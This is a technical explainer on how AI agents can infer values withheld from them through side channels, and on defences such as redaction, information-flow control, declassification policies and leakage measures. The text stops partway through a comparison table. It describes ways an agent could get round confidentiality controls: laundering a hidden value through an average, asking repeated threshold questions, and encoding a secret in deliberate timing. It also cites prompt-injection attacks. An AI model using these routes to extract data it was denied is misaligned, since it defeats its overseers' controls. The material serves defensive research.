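# Side channels through which an AI agent can infer information withheld from it

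## Withheld values and the signals that depend on them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a database, a file system or an e-mail account. Organisations often withhold particular values from an agent, such as a salary, a customer's name or the contents of a file. The agent still receives other information that depends on those values, including a file's size, the time a lookup takes, the error code from a forbidden request, or a total that includes the one amount missing from a table. Any of these can narrow down the withheld value, and some can reveal it completely.

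Agents now handle a lot of data that people want to withhold. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in such systems, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe business agents that read payroll and customer tables and clinical agents that read patient records. They argue that filtering an agent's final answer no longer protects this data, because sensitive information passes through database queries, retrieved rows and tool arguments before the agent answers.

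### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how an agent runs, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, as an example. The program around the model, called the harness, combines instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

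The model never runs a tool itself, so the harness can hold a value that the model does not see. In practice, the agent sees only the text that reaches the model's prompt, and that text accumulates. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the result of the third tool call is still in the prompt at the thirtieth, and the model can combine the two results. The harness replaces the conversation with something shorter only when it grows too long.

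The prompt also holds more than the data the user asked about. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for servers to offer tools and files to models. Under the protocol's *Tools* (2025), a tool result carries content and an error flag, and the harness should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. MCP's rules for files and similar resources let a server attach a size in bytes and the time of the last change. This information is included for good reasons. For example, an agent that never saw an error message could not recover from a mistyped date. Many of the signals discussed here therefore reach the agent by design, in the normal course of work.

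### Keeping a value from the agent

Access control restricts who can read data at its source. Lahjouji and Colaco describe rules that apply to rows, columns or whole documents and can depend on the requester's role or the purpose of the request. For example, a payroll database can return an employee's job title and leave out the salary column. Files give less protection. A spreadsheet usually has no access rules of its own, so an agent that can open it can read all of it.

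Redaction removes the value from text before it reaches the model. When LangChain, a software library for building agents, detects personal data, it can stop with an exception, replace the value with a label naming its type, mask all but the last digits of a card number, or substitute a hash, a code that is always the same for the same value. Every option except the first still reveals something about the value: its type, its last digits, or whether it equals another hidden value.

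Redaction also breaks tasks, because agents rely on details such as file extensions and path structure. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested four models on 200 workflow tasks. The models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks with the raw text, but each completed only 2.5% with generic redaction.

The usual way to let a model use a value without seeing it is to give it a placeholder. The model passes the placeholder to a tool, and the harness substitutes the real value just before the tool runs. In LangChain's example, a user types a social security number, the model handles only a labelled placeholder, and the tool receives the number. According to the documentation, the number may still appear in tool responses, logs and the agent's final output.

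In *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) replace protected values again in whatever the tool sends back. On a shopping task with one model, one-way masking let protected values through in 22.67% of trials, and replacing whole fields at every step cut that to 0.67%. On a hospital-records task, swapping the real values back in before they reached the tools raised the rate of correct answers from 4.83% to 84.17%.

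These leak rates count only cases where a protected value appears in the text, exactly or in a slightly altered form. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot rule out inference from the remaining context, and that the placeholders themselves show how many values of each type there are and which references point to the same one. Xia and Park similarly acknowledge that format, file endings and surrounding text can give information away. In their example, a path to a PDF about laying off an employee loses the user's name, the company's name and the file's name, but still shows a folder called "legal" holding a PDF marked as sensitive. Both papers treat the company that runs the model as the observer, but the model reads the same prompt, so the agent could make the same inferences.

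A stricter method keeps whole tool results out of the prompt. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner in which the harness stores a restricted result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. When the model passes that name to another tool, the harness fills in the contents. An agent can forward three e-mails this way without reading any of them.

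An agent that cannot look inside a variable can complete only what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, where the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response work whatever the data turn out to be. Forwarding e-mails is one such task, but "Complete the tasks due today" is not, because the next step depends on what the list contains. For tasks that depend on the data, their system lets a separate model, with no tools of its own, read the variable and return an answer of a fixed type. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, but a series of answers to different questions can add up. Withholding is rarely total, because when the agent's next step depends on a hidden value, the agent must receive some information that depends on that value.

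### Side channels and covert channels

Suppose an agent is preparing a staffing report for a department. It can read the staff list, the budget and the salary bands of most employees, but the personnel office has withheld one employee's band. The bands are numbered 1 to 16, and the agent has no reason to think any band is more likely than another.

The hidden band is the secret, and the agent is the observer. The observer's prior is what it believes before seeing any signal, here a chance of 1 in 16 for each band. Identifying one of 16 equally likely values takes 4 bits of information, since four yes/no answers can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 cases. Bits are also the usual unit for how much a signal leaks. In a real department the prior would rarely be so even. An agent that knows the employee's job title and the company's pay scale may have a good guess before it calls any tools, and a defender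 can't learn anything about the tools from a correct guess of that kind.

A side channel is a signal that depends on a secret but was not meant to carry it. In an inference attack, an observer deduces a protected value from information it is allowed to see. An agent can do this without malice, for example by working out the withheld band while trying to make a budget add up.

Covert channels were studied before side channels, and people often confuse the two. The term "covert channel" comes from Lampson (1973). *A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Access rules can stop the service from reading anything the customer has not given it. The confinement problem is how to also stop the service from sending its owner the data it was given.

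Lampson listed ways in which the data could escape. The service could write it to a file in the owner's directory, or encode it in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It could hold files open and release them in a pattern that a second program detects by trying to open the same files. It could also vary its load on the machine, which another program could detect as changes in the system's speed. Lampson kept the name "covert channels" for those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system. Later writers extended the term to channels that use stored data, such as the file pattern. In current use, a covert channel is one that a sender deliberately uses to pass information against the rules.

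A side channel lacks that sender. In Lampson's examples, the service cooperates with its owner by encoding the data in a signal. Lampson noted that a suitable code gets data through reliably as long as the service has some effect on the system, however small. In the staffing example, the payroll tool may be correctly written and free of malicious code. If it runs one more check for senior staff, its response time still depends on the band, whether or not anyone intended that. The observer only has to notice the delay and know roughly what causes it. So a defender who has searched every tool for malicious code and found none has ruled out a deliberate sender in those tools but has learned little about side channels. Without a sender to encode the secret clearly, though, the observer may need many repeated requests to interpret a faint or noisy signal.

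Outputs that somebody sends on purpose are another source of confusion. Nobody designs the length of an encrypted record or the delay before a reply as a message about the secret. The finance office, however, wants the agent to have a department's payroll total, and anyone who knows all the other salaries can subtract them to get the missing one. A yes/no answer to "is this employee above band 8?" is also deliberate, and in the staffing example it halves the possibilities each agent has to consider. Such values, computed from the secret and shown in its place, are derived projections. Lampson's bill is also a derived projection, since it is what Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, calls a declared output.

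Incidental signals and deliberate outputs need different remedies. A tool can pad its records to a fixed length or delay its replies to a fixed time, and the agent loses speed or storage but no information it needs. A payroll total, however, will always depend on the payroll. Lampson saw that restricting the form of the bill could cut its capacity to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. Somebody therefore has to decide how much a deliberate output may reveal and set that limit in a declassification policy.

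### Noninterference, explicit flows and implicit flows

The strictest standard for a hidden value is noninterference: changing the secret changes nothing the observer can see. Write *s* for the secret, *p* for everything else that goes into the run, and *V*(*s*, *p*) for all that the observer sees. Noninterference requires

*V*(*s*, *p*) = *V*(*s′*, *p*) for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*.

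If the output is partly random, as it is for most language models, the two sides must have the same probability distribution. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, adapts this idea to agents and makes an exception for flows that a policy explicitly permits.

A program can fail the test without ever printing the secret. In these three lines `band` is secret and the agent can read `status`:

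```
status = "routine"
if band >= 13:
    status = "needs director's approval"
```

An agent that reads "needs director's approval" knows that the band is 13, 14, 15 or 16. If it reads "routine", it knows the band is none of those, even though the third line never ran. This is an implicit flow, because the secret affects which action the program takes and the agent sees that action. If the program contained `status = band` or `status = band + 100`, the flow would be explicit, because the program would write the secret, or a value computed from it, where the agent can read it.

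Tools that guard against explicit flows can miss implicit ones. *SPA* (2026) summarises classical information-flow control, which gives each value a security class and lets it move only where the class permits. A tracker that follows copied data would label `band` as secret but would not flag `status`, which only ever holds one of two fixed phrases.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their system guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that the secret does not alter public data along any given path through the program, but it may still influence which path the program takes. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets. They judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would effectively forbid almost any publicly visible action after a tool had read something secret. Their assumed adversary is an outsider who watches the agent's tool calls, but an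 agent that watches its tools can use the same gap to infer information withheld from it.

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to a builder who can adopt only one advanced mechanism, because it is the only one in their comparison that covers both leaks from combined data and inference across a session. A particular system may cover much less, so a defender can't rely on the method's name alone and needs to check which flows the system's guarantee includes.

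### What the agent still sees

In the staffing example, the agent never receives the hidden band itself. It still sees five kinds of signal that can depend on it:

- **Lengths and sizes.** If a payroll record stores the band as plain digits, bands 10 to 16 make the file one byte longer than bands 1 to 9.
- **Response times.** An extra approval check may delay a lookup for senior staff. MCP's description of tool results includes no field for elapsed time, so the agent needs a harness that reports it or a tool that reads a clock.
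- **Error codes and refusals.** A request to enter a bonus may fail only for employees above a certain band.
- **Derived projections.** These include the department's payroll total, a salary range, a yes/no answer about a threshold, or a disguised number in place of the band.
- **Audit metadata.** This means records about access to the data, such as the time of the last change, the number of times someone opened the file, or a hash of its contents.

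Because earlier signals stay in the prompt, the agent can combine them with later ones. Suppose the file's size shows that the band has two digits, which leaves seven possibilities. If the status line from the three-line program then reads "routine", only bands 10, 11 and 12 remain.

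## Deciding what may be released

Few useful systems satisfy noninterference. A login page violates it because rejecting a password reveals that the guess was wrong. Publishing a department's average salary also violates it, because the average depends on every salary. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers wanted a definition that could distinguish a login page from a program that prints the whole password, since noninterference rejects both. The staffing agent has the same difficulty because it must know whether a director has to approve the plan, which depends on the hidden band.

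A designer therefore has to state which facts about the secret the agent may learn. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, describes a precise way to do this. The designer sorts the possible secrets into groups and lets the observer learn only which group the secret is in. If the agent may learn only whether a director must approve, there are two groups, bands 1 to 12 and bands 13 to 16. Noninterference puts all 16 bands in one group, so the agent learns nothing about the band, while giving each band its own group lets the agent learn the exact band.

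In the notation used earlier, let *f*(*s*) be the fact that the policy releases. The system obeys the policy if

*V*(*s*, *p*) = *V*(*s′*, *p*) for every *p*, whenever *f*(*s*) = *f*(*s′*).

A tester can run the payroll tool with band 3 and again with band 9. Both are below 13, so any difference in what the agent sees breaks the policy, even one byte in a file size. The test covers only the signals that the designer included in *V*, so it will miss a leak through response times if the designer left them out.

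### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sorted the published approaches by four questions. The table gives one policy for the hidden band under each.

| Question | A policy for the hidden band | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What may the agent learn? | Only whether the band is 13 or higher | Who can trigger the answer, and when |
| Who controls the release? | Only the personnel office, which owns the record | How much the office releases |
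| Where in the system does the release happen? | Only in the approval checker | What the checker puts in its answer |
| When may it happen? | Only after the department head signs the budget | Everything after the signature |

Some "when" policies rely on computing effort instead of an event. They require that nobody be able to work out the secret in a reasonable time. This guarantee is stronger for larger secrets. It gives little protection to a salary band with 16 possible values, because an observer can quickly try them all.

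A policy that addresses only one of these questions can fail on another. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. The policy doesn't specify who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones at each purchase and collect the whole number. Similarly, an agent that may ask one question per report about a threshold it chooses could identify the band after four reports. For this reason, Askarov and Sabelfeld argue in *Localized Delimited Release* for combining defences along several dimensions, and they combine "what" with "where".

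*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime in which a person can approve a single release of sensitive data. The approval names the process that sends the data, the recipient, the exact content and the version of each source, and it expires when the runtime sends the message. The data keeps its labels when it passes to another process inside the system, so an agent can't get around the approval by handing the data to a helper. The drawback is that a person must decide on each such release.

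### Delimited release and laundering

Sabelfeld and Myers proposed delimited release to enforce the "what" part of a policy in a program. The programmer marks each expression that the program may reveal, called an escape hatch, with the word `declassify`. The program is secure if the secrets affect its public results only through the values that the escape hatches had at the start of the run. With escape hatches *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, this is the grouping rule above, where *f*(*s*) is the list of their starting values. An escape hatch can also involve public data, for example to release a document only if a payment is large enough.

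The phrase "at the start of the run" matters because of laundering, in which someone uses a permitted release to get out more than its designer intended. Suppose a program may publish an average salary:

```
average = declassify((pay_1 + pay_2 + ... + pay_n) / n)
```

Suppose a program uses `declassify` to release the average of a list of salaries. An attacker who can add code before that line can copy one employee's salary into every slot in the list, so that the program releases that salary as the "average". A check that secrets leave only through `declassify` would accept the altered program, since the release still happens in the same unchanged line.

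Delimited release rejects the altered program. Suppose two employees earn 2 and 3 in one case, and 3 and 2 in another. The starting average is the same, so the results should match, but the program prints 2 in one case and 3 in the other.

Laundering of this kind is a plausible risk for agents that handle hidden values by name. An agent that can pass a hidden cell from one tool to another could copy it over a whole spreadsheet column and then request the column's average, which it is allowed to see. The average would equal the hidden value, so the agent would learn it without reading the cell directly.

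In another example from Sabelfeld and Myers, a shop's program is allowed to reveal whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough money for an item. A loop that repeatedly changes the price and subtracts it from the balance can extract the balance one bit at a time. Delimited release rejects this loop because the policy allows only comparing the original balance with the original price.

Sabelfeld and Myers also give a compile-time check that enforces the property by forbidding a program from changing any variable in an escape hatch before declassifying it. The check is stricter than necessary. For example, it rejects a program that replaces a secret number with its parity and then releases the parity, even though the parity reveals less than the number.

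Delimited release has several gaps that matter for agents:

- **Repeated runs.** The definition covers one run. A tool that answers a single threshold question satisfies it for any threshold, and an agent can call the tool again with another. Sabelfeld and Sands make a similar point about a policy that allows a secret to be compared with chosen values, which can in principle reveal everything.
- **Reversible disguises.** If a function gives a different output for every secret, the definition treats releasing the output as equivalent to releasing the secret. A designer who marks a hash of the band as releasable has therefore allowed the band itself, unless two bands happen to share a hash.
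- **Alternatives.** The original definition cannot express a policy such as "the agent may learn either of these two employees' bands, but not both".
- **Time.** The definition compares the final results of runs that finish. It ignores how long a run takes and whether it finishes at all.

### Robust declassification

Delimited release limits what a system releases but doesn't stop an attacker from choosing when. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic address this in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, where they call a system's declassification robust if an attacker can't affect what information the system releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who tampers with the system then learns no more than one who only watches, so a designer can check the releases that happen in normal use without working through every possible attack.

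In their example, a program copies a secret *z* to a public place if a switch *x* is on. An attacker who can flip *x* controls whether the release happens, and one who can overwrite *z* with another secret controls which secret is released. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

When the agent is the observer, its tool arguments count as the attacker's input. An approval checker is robust if its threshold is fixed at 13, but not if the agent can choose the threshold. Many useful tools take arguments, so Myers and colleagues added a weaker version called qualified robustness. It lets the designer endorse particular untrusted inputs, which means treating them as trusted from then on. In the staffing example, the harness could endorse a threshold only if it appears in the company's approval rules.

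Robustness doesn't limit how much a system releases, so a designer also needs a "what" policy. For example, a tool that always prints the band is robust because no attacker can change what it does.

Published agent systems usually treat an outsider as the attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a robust declassification policy for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. The policy allows the post if only trusted data has influenced the agent or if every member of the channel may already read the content, and otherwise asks the user. This rule stops instructions hidden in an e-mail from triggering a release. It wouldn't limit which questions the agent itself asks about a hidden value, because it treats an agent that has read only trusted data as trustworthy.

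*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outsider can obtain private information by influencing whether a release check runs. The attacks targeted a privacy prompt that told the model to verify identity and consent whenever it received a request for information. In one attack, the outsider asked the agent to clean up a page that mixed true and false records about a person. The agent refused to delete the true records, which revealed which ones were true. A clean-up job doesn't look like a request for information, so the model may never start the checks.

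Three attacks of this general kind leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items. Shim and colleagues then moved the check outside the agent's conversation, to a program that inspects every write and share. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best other defence. Their design doesn't cover side channels such as network traffic analysis.

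### FIDES, step by step

The Microsoft planner that stores tool results in variables is called FIDES. Costa and colleagues built it to combine labels, hidden variables and restricted answers. It works as follows:

1. **Label the data.** Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label, such as a list of permitted readers, and an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from two documents may go only to people who could read both.
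2. **Hide what is too restricted.** If a field in a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES puts only that field in a variable. The other fields stay visible.
3. **Query the variable.** The agent can ask a separate model about the contents, and it specifies the format of the answer. Constrained decoding, a technique that prevents a model from producing anything outside a given format, enforces this. The answer goes into a new variable.
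4. **Inspect the answer.** If the agent needs the answer to plan its next step, it opens the new variable. The conversation then takes on the answer's label as well as its own.
5. **Check each tool call.** Before a tool runs, a policy engine compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the tool's policy, and blocks the call if they don't fit.

In the staffing example, the payroll record would arrive with the job title visible and the band in a variable. The agent could ask whether the band is 13 or higher, request a boolean (true or false), and open the result.

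Costa and colleagues rank the answer formats by how much information they can carry. A boolean can carry the least, a choice from a fixed list can carry more, and free text has no limit. The label records the format, so a policy can allow a boolean from a source while blocking free text from the same source.

The ordering is coarse. An answer chosen from a list of all 16 bands has a limited format, yet it reveals the band completely. The labels also don't reflect how many questions were asked. When FIDES combines two labels it keeps the higher format, so ten yes/no answers carry the same boolean label as one. Costa and colleagues mention that the planner could keep a full history and check policies against it. A designer could use that history to limit the number of questions.

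FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against any of the planners. This is good evidence that FIDES stops injected instructions from causing forbidden actions. The tests don't show whether it can keep confidential data, such as a salary band, from the agent, because FIDES created variables only for untrusted data and didn't use constrained decoding.

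The released version of FIDES has a similar emphasis. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a library for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted content from the main model. In Microsoft's example, a file of passwords and keys is labeled "trusted" and "private", so its text enters the model's context, and the policy stops the agent only from posting it in public. A tool with no labels counts as trusted and public. Anyone who wants to withhold a value from the agent itself would have to deliberately put it in a variable.

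### What explicit secrecy covers

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues defined this property in *Explicit Secrecy* to capture what taint trackers achieve. A taint tracker marks secret data and follows the mark as a program copies the data or computes with it.

A test for explicit secrecy takes the steps a program performed in one run, without the decisions that led to them, and applies them to a different secret. The program fails if the public results can change. Formally, if *g* is the combined effect of the steps on the stored data, then for any two sets of data *d*₁ and *d*₂ with the same public part, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also have the same public part.

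The three-line program from the previous section passes despite its implicit flow. For band 14, it writes "routine" and then "needs director's approval", and those two steps produce the same text whatever the band is. A program that contains `status = band` fails because that step copies the secret.

Neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other. For example, a program might print the band if the band is 5, and otherwise print the number 5. It always prints 5, so it satisfies noninterference, but it fails explicit secrecy because one of its paths copies the band to the output.

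FIDES therefore misses implicit flows, and its guarantee also doesn't cover timing or packet length. Costa and colleagues found full noninterference too restrictive for agents and consider explicit secrecy a practical compromise. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks personal data in Android apps, use the same compromise.

Schoepe and colleagues also give a technical reason for ignoring implicit flows. These flows are hard to track in real programming languages, especially where a tool can't easily predict what the untaken branch would have done. They accept that this leaves a gap, which is most serious when an attacker writes the code and can choose which flows to use.

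Some evidence suggests that the compromise works for ordinary software. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) studied JavaScript programs and found that light taint tracking was enough for most of the security problems they examined, though some privacy-related code needed stronger tracking. Hiding a salary from an agent is closer to those privacy cases, so a defender shouldn't assume that explicit secrecy is enough.

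### A type for classified values

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) enforce the rules in a programming language. Their agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools one by one, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. To write a file or use the network, a program needs a capability, a value that grants permission for that action. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use.

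Secret data arrives in a wrapper type called `Classified`. The agent's code can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure, meaning it holds no capabilities and so can't write, send or print anything. The result is also wrapped in `Classified`. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real value on a separate channel. Unwrapping the data requires a special permission that the agent doesn't have.

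The staffing agent could use this design to compute whether the band is 13 or higher and show the answer to the user, without learning either the band or the answer. It could also send classified text to a trusted local model for a summary, and the summary would stay wrapped.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials for each of two models, with and without the wrapper. Of these, 120 combined an ordinary task with an injected instruction, and the other 11 were direct or deceptive requests for secrets. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

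| Model | With the wrapper | Without it, all trials | Without it, requests for secrets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 27.3% |

The wrapper didn't reduce the agents' usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of tasks with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower figure may come from their set-up, because without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

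These trials tested for secret content in the output, so they would miss a secret the agent had worked out from other signals. The design also does not cover leaks through timing or termination. The agent writes the function that runs on the secret, so it could make that function take longer for some values than for others. The delay would be a covert channel because the agent would be creating it on purpose. The compiler also does not control external programs that the agent starts.

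### Minimum-Necessary Communication

The `Classified` wrapper suits tasks that an agent can finish without learning anything about the secret. When the agent needs some fact to choose its next step, somebody has to decide which fact to give it. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, Minimum-Necessary Communication, for systems in which one agent may see private data and has to tell other agents something about it.

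The application's developer writes a list of possible messages, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary, a single derived fact or a bare confirmation. The system discards any message that breaks the rules or doesn't give the recipient enough information to do its job, then sends the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk. For example, a payroll agent could send the pay band, a salary range or "director's approval needed". The last would be enough for the staffing report.

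Each message carries a contract that specifies its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and expiry time, where it may go next, and whether an agent may store it in memory. Together, these terms address all four of Sabelfeld and Sands's questions. A monitor enforces the contract each time an agent forwards, logs, stores or retrieves the message. Anything derived from the message inherits the contract, which can then only be made stricter.

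Xu and colleagues trained or prompted five kinds of attacker to guess the secret, first from the system's public output alone and then from that output plus the internal messages, tool arguments, logs and memory. The excess leakage is the gain in accuracy, and they report the largest gain among the five attackers. They ran 200 scheduling and coordination scenarios on each of three models, for 600 runs per method.

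| Method | Excess accuracy, in percentage points | Runs with direct exposure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sharing | 32.6 | 31.2% | 37.3% |
| Monitor that controls where messages go | 24.6 | 28.2% | 40.2% |
| Rewriting messages, with no later control | 6.3 | 0.9% | 32.5% |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 3.5 | 0.3% | 56.7% |
| The same, with a limit on total risk | 2.6 | 0.2% | 47.3% |

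The monitor blocked more than 99% of forbidden uses in a separate test, but the messages it allowed still gave attackers most of the signal. Searching for exposed values is not enough. With rewriting, forbidden values appeared directly in only 0.9% of runs, yet the best attacker still gained 6.3 points.

Xu and colleagues also tested redaction and access control over individual facts, in settings where an attacker could deduce the secret by combining several harmless-looking facts about purchasing, medical referrals or staffing. Unrestricted messages raised the accuracy of attackers based on three models by 32.7, 67.3 and 54.2 points. Redaction and access control reduced this gain but didn't remove it, because the remaining facts were still correlated with the secret. With Minimum-Necessary Communication, the gain was zero for all three attackers.

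The contracts still matter after a message is delivered, because they limit later uses such as forwarding or storage. Xu and colleagues kept the message text the same and changed only the enforcement. A system that only rewrote messages allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, while Minimum-Necessary Communication allowed 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of the permitted messages.

A stricter limit on total risk protects privacy but makes the agent less useful. When Xu and colleagues relaxed the limit from 0.1 to 1.0 on their scale, task completion rose from 42.1% to 56.7%, and the excess rose from 1.2 to 4.8 points. Some tasks had no safe message because the recipient needed evidence drawn from the private data. In 400 cases that included such tasks, unrestricted sharing completed 86.5% of them and exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. Minimum-Necessary Communication completed 68.4% and exposed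 information in 4.2%. Handing the private part of the work to a trusted broker raised completion to 80.4% and cut exposure to 1.6%.

These figures depend on the attackers. The models used in the main scenarios had only seven or eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might infer more from the same messages. The method also picks the least risky sufficient message from the developer's list, so it can't find a better one that the developer left out. If every message on the list reveals the band, the system has to refuse, ask the user or pass the work to a broker, and even a refusal can reveal information.

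## Calculating how much a signal can reveal

A designer choosing between two release policies, or deciding whether a small leak is acceptable, needs to know how much the released facts narrow down the secret. Quantitative information flow is the field that calculates this. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) presents it as a way to relax noninterference and tolerate small leaks that a working system can't avoid.

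The calculation starts from the observer's prior and from a description of how the signal depends on the secret.

### A signal as a table of probabilities

That description is a table with one row for each possible secret and one column for each possible observation. Each entry is *P*(*o*|*s*), the probability of observation *o* if the secret is *s*, so every row adds up to 1. Researchers call such a table a channel, even when nobody is sending anything through it.

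Suppose the payroll tool runs an extra check for bands 13 and above, and the agent can tell only whether a lookup was fast or slow. With invented figures, the table might look like this:

| Hidden band | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Each band from 1 to 12 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Each band from 13 to 16 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The full table has 16 rows, but the first 12 are identical and so are the last four. The agent can never use this signal to tell apart two bands with identical rows, however many lookups it makes. If all the rows were the same, the signal would satisfy noninterference.

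In a deterministic signal, a given secret always produces the same observation, so each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The status line from the three-line program is deterministic, because bands 1 to 12 always give "routine". A deterministic signal therefore sorts the secrets into groups, as a release policy does.

A column can also stand for a combination of signals, such as a fast lookup together with a "routine" status. A tester can fill in the table for a simple tool by reading the code, but has to estimate it from many runs for a complicated one, which introduces statistical problems.

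### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the observer is about the secret:

*H*(*S*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) log₂(1/*P*(*s*))

With 16 equally likely bands, the entropy is 4 bits. If the employee's job title gives band 12 a probability of one half, and the other 15 bands share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 2.95 bits.

After an observation, the agent has a new set of probabilities with its own entropy. The average of these entropies, weighted by how often each observation occurs, is the remaining uncertainty, *H*(*S*|*O*). Mutual information is the difference between the two:

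*I*(*S*;*O*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*O*)

With 16 equally likely bands, the agent starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. The status line reads "routine" three quarters of the time, which leaves 12 bands and 3.58 bits of uncertainty. It reads "needs director's approval" one quarter of the time, which leaves four bands and 2 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 3.19 bits, so the mutual information is 0.81 bits. The same calculation for the response times gives only 0.30 bits, because a slow lookup might come from any band.

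### The chance of a correct guess

When Smith wrote, most researchers in the field measured leakage by mutual information. Smith objected that it says little about a basic threat, which is that the observer guesses the secret correctly in one try, and proposed measuring that chance directly. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its likeliest value:

Vul(*S*) = maxₛ *P*(*s*)

Once the observer has the signal, it guesses whichever secret is now likeliest. The average chance that this guess is right is the conditional vulnerability:

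Vul(*S*|*O*) = Σₒ maxₛ *P*(*s*) *P*(*o*|*s*)

Taking log₂(1/Vul) converts a vulnerability into bits, and the result is called min-entropy. Min-entropy leakage is the drop in min-entropy that the signal causes:

leakage = log₂( Vul(*S*|*O*) / Vul(*S*) )

One bit of leakage therefore doubles the chance of a correct guess, and two bits quadruple it. In the response-time example, the chance rises from 1/16 (6.3%) to (0.8 + 0.9)/16 (10.6%), a leakage of 0.77 bits.

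The chance that a single guess succeeds also limits how well several guesses can do. Smith points out that *m* guesses succeed at most *m* times as often as one, so a secret that is likely to be guessed in a few tries must already be fairly likely to be guessed on the first.

Leakage compares the agent's chance of guessing correctly before and after it sees the signal, so it can look small when the agent already knows a lot. If the job title alone makes band 12 50% likely, the status line raises the chance of a correct guess only to 53.3%. That is a leakage of 0.09 bits, yet the agent will be right more than half the time. A defender therefore needs both percentages as well as the number of bits.

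### Leakage from the salary band

When all secrets are equally likely and the signal is deterministic, the leakage depends only on how many groups the signal sorts the secrets into. Suppose it sorts the 16 bands into *k* groups. A group of *n* bands contains the secret with probability *n*/16, and the agent then guesses right with probability 1/*n*, so each group adds 1/16 to the chance of a correct guess, whatever its size. The total is *k*/16, which is *k* times the chance without the signal, so the leakage is log₂ *k*. Smith proves this for any number of equally likely secrets.

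| What the agent sees | Outcomes (*k*) | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status line | 2 | 2/16 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Status line and file size | 3 | 3/16 | 1.58 bits | 1.42 bits |
| A known code, different for every band | 16 | 16/16 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The file size separates one-digit bands from two-digit bands, which also leaks 1 bit on its own. Together the two signals leak 1.58 bits instead of 2 because they overlap, as no one-digit band needs a director's approval. Adding up the leakage of separate signals can therefore overstate the total, so a defender needs a table of the combinations to get the right figure.

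Counting a signal's possible outcomes also gives a limit that holds for any prior, even when the signal is noisy. Each of the *k* terms in the formula for conditional vulnerability is at most Vul(*S*), so a signal with *k* possible outcomes can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most *k*. A defender can therefore use the limit without knowing what the agent already believes. (Differential privacy, a standard for released statistics, also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior.) The limit is of little use when the agent's initial guess is already likely to be right. If that chance is 50%, for example, the limit for a two-outcome signal is 100%.

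Four well-chosen yes/no answers are enough to identify the band. If it is 11, for example, the agent can ask whether it is above 8 (yes), 12 (no), 10 (yes) and 11 (no). Each answer halves the possibilities, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. The four answers have 16 possible combinations, one for each band, so the chance of a correct guess is 16/16.

### Why the choice of measure matters

For the salary band, the two measures roughly agree. Smith constructed a pair of programs for which they give opposite advice. In one version of the example, the secret is a random 64-bit number:

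- **Program A** prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1.
- **Program B** always prints the last 9 bits of the number.

| | Mutual information | Remaining entropy | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
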